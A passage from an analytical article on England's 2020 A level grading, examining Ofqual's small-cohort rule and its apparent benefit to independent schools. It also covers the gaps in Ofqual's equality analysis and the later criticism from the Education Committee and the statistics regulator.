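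Taylor, Ofqual's chair, gave a clearer answer in September, in a written statement from Ofqual to the House of Commons Education Committee. He accepted that being unable to standardise very small classes had benefited smaller schools and "private schools in particular", and added, "We knew about this, but were unable to find a solution". The committee's *Oral evidence* (2020) lists him among the witnesses at a hearing on 2 September. According to FE Week's *Ofqual’s independence questioned as regulator buried its head in the sand*, the committee later wrote to the education secretary that Ofqual had recognised the benefit to private and smaller schools. Ofqual had therefore considered the advantage, contrary to the Tes report, although the report was right that Ofqual had published no analysis of it.

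Taylor also argued that standardisation had reduced private schools' relative advantage overall. This is true of top grades if the alternative was CAGs for everyone. The gap between independent schools and comprehensives at A or above was 27.7 points in the final grades and 26.6 in the calculated grades, though it had been only 23.8 in 2019. At C or above, the gap was wider in the calculated grades, at 15.1 points compared with 10.0 in the final grades, and close to the 15.6 of 2019.

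### What changed after the reversal

Small and large classes were treated alike in the final grades, but independent schools still had the largest rise in top grades of any major type of centre. Whittaker (2020), in *Private schools got biggest top A-levels boost after grade U-turn*, reported that the share of grades at A or above rose 16.6 points at independent schools, from 44.3% to 60.9%, and 12.7 points at state schools, from 23% to 35.7%. These figures came from the Department for Education's *16 to 19 performance* (2020), which warned that changes since 2019 might reflect the new way of awarding grades rather than better performance.

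A larger rise at independent schools therefore does not show that the small-cohort rule was responsible, but the rule may have contributed to their lead in the calculated grades. Top grades rose twice as much at independent schools as at comprehensives in the calculated grades (5.4 points against 2.7), but only 1.3 times as much in the final grades (17.1 against 13.2). If standardisation had removed the same proportion of teachers' generosity everywhere, the ratio would have been about 1.3 in the calculated grades too. It removed a smaller proportion at independent schools than at comprehensives, as one would expect if more of the independent schools' grades depended on CAGs.

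In *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020*, Ofqual researchers Stratton, Zanin and Noden (2021) examined whether the CAGs themselves had favoured particular types of school. They compared the CAGs with exam results from 2018 and 2019, using data on 18-year-olds who took three A levels. Their models allowed for students' GCSE scores and backgrounds, and for the centre's intake, class sizes and past results.

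Among otherwise similar students, the odds of an A or above were 1.29 times as high at independent schools as at mainstream state schools in 2019, and 1.98 times as high in 2020. For a student with a 30% chance at a state school, the chance at an independent school rose from about 36% to 46%. The relative odds of a C or above did not change notably. The average grade at independent schools rose by only about 0.06 of a grade relative to mainstream state schools.

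The comparison at A or above overstates the change for many independent schools. The models estimated a separate effect for centres whose students had high average GCSE scores, and these centres did relatively worse in 2020 than before. If the independent school was in this group and the state school had an average intake, the same student's chance would have risen only from about 36% to 40%.

Stratton and colleagues did not claim that attending an independent school caused the difference. Data on student backgrounds were often missing for these schools, and teachers may have been right that some students would have done unusually well. The study covers CAGs, not calculated grades, so it does not directly measure the rule's effect.

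It does, however, bear on Ofqual's decision to rely on CAGs in small classes. Average grades rose by 0.77 of a grade in small cohorts and by 0.47 in others. Most of the difference disappeared after allowing for subject, type of school and other factors, but small cohorts still gained about 0.06 of a grade relative to medium-sized ones. Stratton and colleagues suggested that because past results vary more in small groups, teachers had less to base their judgements on and were perhaps more generous. If so, the rule gave CAGs the most weight in the classes where teachers were most generous.

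## Why could Ofqual report no bias while independent schools gained most?

Ofqual looked for bias by comparing groups of students, such as boys with girls or students from poorer and richer areas. It did not test whether the process had favoured one type of school. Top grades could therefore rise most at independent schools while the gaps between groups of students hardly changed. Ofqual's sample also seems to have left out many of the small classes in which teachers' grades counted most.

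### What the law required

Section 149 of the *Equality Act 2010* requires public authorities to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate conduct that the Act prohibits, to advance equality of opportunity between people who share a protected characteristic and people who do not, and to foster good relations between them. Authorities must consider these aims when they make decisions, but the duty does not require them to produce equal results.

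The Act lists eight characteristics for this purpose: age, disability, gender reassignment, pregnancy and maternity, race, religion or belief, sex, and sexual orientation. Neither social class nor type of school is among them. Part 1 of the Act contains a separate duty on socio-economic inequality, but it was not in force in England in 2020.

Ofqual's analysis covered only part of this list. It had data on sex, ethnicity and special educational needs, which are a rough proxy for disability. It had no data on religion or sexual orientation, and it could not compare age groups because the sample included only 18-year-olds. It also covered SES and free school meals, which are not on the list.

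The law explains why an equality analysis would not normally cover school type, but it did not stop Ofqual from checking. Ofqual did publish results by type of centre in a separate chapter of its interim report, where it wrote that the uneven increases reflected "differences in a typical year". Its own table suggests that the changes were more uneven than usual. Excluding the mixed "other" category, the changes at A or above ranged from −1.9 to −1.1 percentage points between 2018 and 2019, a spread of 0.8, and from 0.3 to 4.7 between 2019 and 2020, a spread of 4.4.

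The regression tested for changes in the gaps between groups of students but had no term for a change at independent schools, so it could not have detected an extra rise in grades there. Any such rise would have shown up in the unexplained variation, the general effect of the year, or categories such as "SES unknown".

A year later, Ofqual did compare types of centre in its equality analysis. Between 2019 and 2021, students at independent schools gained 0.11 of a grade relative to students at academies with similar GCSE results. FFT Education Datalab's *A level results 2021* (2021) put the gain at A or above at 5.1 percentage points. Teachers set the 2021 grades without the statistical model, so these figures are not evidence about the small-cohort rule, but they show that the comparison was feasible.

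As Ofqual had told Channel 4, the 2020 model did not distinguish between types of centre, and Lee and colleagues argued that including this information would have been inappropriate. Omitting it prevents one kind of bias, in which a model treats two identical classes differently because one is at a private school. But a rule based on class size can still favour schools with small classes.

### Entries with no known background

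About one A level entry in six in Ofqual's 2020 sample (77,479 of 471,229) had no known SES, and nearly as many lacked data on ethnicity and free school meals. These gaps might have hidden an advantage for private school students, but independent schools accounted for only 34% of the A level entries with unknown SES, or about 26,000. Sixth-form and other colleges accounted for 57%. At GCSE, independent schools accounted for 82% of the entries with unknown SES.

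This group's results fit that mix. In the calculated grades, 28.7% of its entries received an A or above, close to the figure for high-SES students and far below the 48.6% at independent schools.

Missing data reduced the weight of independent schools in the comparison. SES was unknown for 44% of their entries, compared with 3% at academies and almost none at comprehensives. Independent schools supplied 12.5% of the whole sample but only about 8% of the entries with known SES. Even if all these entries came from high SES students, they would make up only a quarter of the high SES group. An extra rise of three percentage points at independent schools would then have widened the SES gap by about 0.7 points, and by less if some of their students were in the middle or low groups.

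Lee and colleagues argued that the missing data did not undermine their conclusions, because the proportion missing was similar in all three years. At independent schools it was 42% in 2018 and 44% in 2019 and 2020. This is a reasonable defence of the trends among students with known SES, but it does not cover students whose SES was unknown. Those students' results give little sign of a hidden advantage, since their share of entries at A or above rose by 0.6 percentage points, compared with 0.8 among everyone else.

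That rise is oddly small. If a third of the group attended schools where top grades had risen by 4.7 points, the group should have gained well over a point from them alone. If the group's college entries rose by 0.3 points, as they did at colleges nationally, its independent school entries can have risen by only about one point. Most of the independent schools' gain must have been somewhere else, most likely outside the sample.

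### Small classes missing from the sample

In the sample as a whole, the share of entries at A or above rose by 0.7 percentage points, from 24.6% to 25.3%, compared with 2.4 points nationally.

Ofqual left out subjects whose exams had changed too recently, including mathematics. Leaving them out cannot explain the difference, because top grades in mathematics rose by only 0.8 points. Top grades in the subjects that Ofqual kept, weighted by entries, rose by about 2.4 points nationally, the same as in all subjects together. The difference must therefore come from the entries that Ofqual dropped within the subjects it kept, roughly one entry in seven.

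Ofqual kept a centre's entries in a subject only if the centre had 18-year-olds taking it in 2018, 2019 and 2020. This made the years easier to compare, but it removed classes that ran irregularly, which tend to be small. For example, a school might have entered two students for Latin in 2018, none in 2019 and three in 2020. If it had no entries in 2017, its size measure in 2020 would be 2.4, so its students would receive their CAGs but would not appear in the equality analysis. The sample also excluded every centre that was new to a subject, all of which received their CAGs under the small-cohort rule.

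The teachers' grades also suggest that the sample had relatively few classes in which CAGs carried weight. Lee and colleagues' figures imply that the share of grades at A or above was 11.6 percentage points higher in the sample's CAGs than in the 2019 results, close to the national increase of 12.5 points. But only about 6% of the sample's increase remained in its calculated grades, compared with 19% nationally.

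Small classes are probably not the whole explanation. For the figures to add up, top grades among the dropped entries would have to have risen by something like 12 points, which is about what they would have gained if every one of them had received its CAG. Many of these entries came from students who were not 18, and some of those were in large classes. Two other things may have contributed:

- Some students could not get a CAG in 2020, for instance because they had studied outside a school. If they were weaker than average, their absence raised the national results.
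- The national figures for 2019 are those of results day, before reviews of marking had raised some grades. If the sample used the later grades, its rise would look smaller.

The main regression was even less likely to reflect small classes, since it used only the ten most popular subjects. None of these subjects exceeded the national prediction at A or above by more than 1.7 percentage points. Lee and colleagues later ran separate models for music, German and Latin because these subjects have many small classes. These models were a sensible addition, but they still compared groups of students rather than types of school.

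### Three standards of fairness

A complete sample would not have settled the dispute, because Ofqual and its critics meant different things by fairness.

Ofqual's equality analysis treated the process as fair if it left existing attainment gaps roughly unchanged. Lee and colleagues explained that differences between groups can have complex causes, and that an unbiased assessment would show real differences in attainment without creating or removing them. The 2020 grades were supposed to match what students would have achieved in exams, so the gaps in earlier exam results were the natural comparison.

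The critics of the small-cohort rule wanted equally able students to have the same chance of a top grade wherever they studied. A process can pass Ofqual's test without meeting this standard. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 high SES and 1,000 low SES students, some attend schools with small classes and the rest attend schools with large ones. Under exams, 30% of the high SES students and 20% of the low SES students get an A at both kinds of school. In 2020, generous teacher grades raise both figures by 10 percentage points at the small-class schools, while the figures at the large-class schools stay the same.

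| Group | At small-class schools | At large-class schools | A grades under exams | A grades in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High SES | 200 | 800 | 300 (30%) | 320 (32%) |
| Low SES | 100 | 900 | 200 (20%) | 210 (21%) |

The SES gap grows from 10 percentage points to 11. Ofqual accepted a change of that size in the real free school meals gap as normal variation. But a high SES student now has a 40% chance of an A at a small-class school, while an equally able high SES student at a large-class school has a 30% chance. The SES gap grows so little because most students in both groups attend large-class schools. If equal shares of each group attended small-class schools, the gap would not grow at all.

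Many students and parents had a third standard in mind, whether each student received the right grade. Group averages cannot show this, because swapping the grades of two students from similar backgrounds in the same class would have left every figure in the equality analysis unchanged. The best-known worry was that the model could hold down the grades of strong students at schools with weak past results, because nobody at those schools had done so well before.

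In Ofqual's tests on 2019 data, the model put more than 90% of students within one grade of their actual result in 51 of the 55 A levels covered. That is a loose criterion for university applicants, who can lose a place by missing a single grade. The House of Commons Education Committee understood that the final model predicted about 60% of grades exactly, averaged across GCSE and A level subjects.

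Ofqual had endorsed a standard close to the critics'. In its interim report, it called fairness within the 2020 cohort the key purpose of standardisation and said that a grade should represent the same standard "irrespective of the school or college they attended". The small-cohort rule departed from this by letting generous grades stand in small classes.

Ofqual's best reply is that the aim included the words "as far as possible". Using the model for a class of three would have applied the same method as in larger classes but not the same standard, because its predictions for such small classes were too unreliable. In evidence to the House of Commons committee, Ofqual argued that standardisation had still made the results fairer than they would have been without it, but acknowledged that the level of fairness "was not felt to be acceptable".

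This is a good defence of using CAGs in very small classes, but a weaker defence of the claim that there was no evidence of bias. Ofqual could have said that its analysis found no new disadvantage for the groups it had tested, and that the treatment of small classes had probably helped independent schools. The interim report's summary mentioned demographic and socio-economic groups, but concluded more broadly that there was no evidence that the process "has introduced bias". Lee and colleagues were more careful in November, referring only to students with protected characteristics or from disadvantaged backgrounds.

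### How official reviewers judged Ofqual's approach

The Education Committee's *Getting the grades they've earned* (2020) came out in July, a month before the results, and recommended that Ofqual publish the model immediately and explain how it would be fair to schools in particular circumstances. Ofqual declined to publish the full model before results day because it wanted all students to learn their grades at the same time.

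After the reversal, the committee harshly criticised Ofqual in *Cancellation of 2020 exams and 2021 exams series*, a letter from the committee's chair to the education secretary (Halfon, 2020). Halfon concluded that Ofqual had seriously doubted whether it could be fair to individual students but had been reassured by the consistency of the overall results. Ofqual had known about the problem for high achievers at historically weak schools, but had expected their number to be small and had relied on appeals to correct it.

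Ofqual had admitted knowing about the advantage to small schools, and Halfon wrote in his letter that the regulator "chose to carry on". He regretted that Ofqual had not raised its concerns publicly when it gave evidence to the committee in June. He also noted that Ofqual had no specific statutory remit to ensure fairness.

The committee thought that outside scrutiny might have exposed the problems earlier. The Royal Statistical Society had offered to help in April, but it and Ofqual could not agree on confidentiality terms. The society argued that Ofqual should have set out the advantages and disadvantages of alternative models and explained the judgements behind its choice. This would have been particularly useful for the small-cohort rule, because choosing its thresholds meant judging whose grades to protect.

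The committee was most struck that Ofqual had not carried out a meaningful trial run once it had the CAGs. Such a trial could have included a breakdown by type of school. The data Ofqual eventually used for its breakdown arrived only about a week before results day, which left little time to change anything.

The Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics in the UK, was more sympathetic. In August 2020 it supported the decision not to publish the models early, partly because teachers might have adjusted their grades in response. Its March 2021 review, *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*, covered all four UK nations and did not set out to judge any regulator's performance. It found that the teams had acted with integrity on a very difficult task.

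The review accepted that the regulators' equality analyses rested on the premise that attainment gaps should not widen, and that the gaps had not widened. But it criticised the limited public discussion of patterns in the historical data. Past results already differed between groups, and a model built on them would tend to reproduce those differences. Many people believed that the process had disadvantaged poorer students, and the review considered this belief a key cause of public dissatisfaction.

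The review also found that the regulators had checked results largely in aggregate, with limited human review of individual cases, and had left the rest to appeals. It judged that the outcry over students whose grades fell far below their teachers' predictions was foreseeable. The review did not dispute Ofqual's finding on attainment gaps, but did not consider it enough to justify public confidence in the grades.

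The UK Covid-19 Inquiry has since taken evidence on the episode in its module on children and young people. *Corporate Statement of Jenny Oldroyd on behalf of the Department for Education* (Oldroyd, 2025) has separate chapters on the choice of grading method and the publication of the results. The BBC reported that Boris Johnson, prime minister in 2020, told the inquiry that the algorithm had not worked. There appears to be no report from this module yet. The inquiry's seventh report, published in November 2026, is about testing, tracing and isolation.
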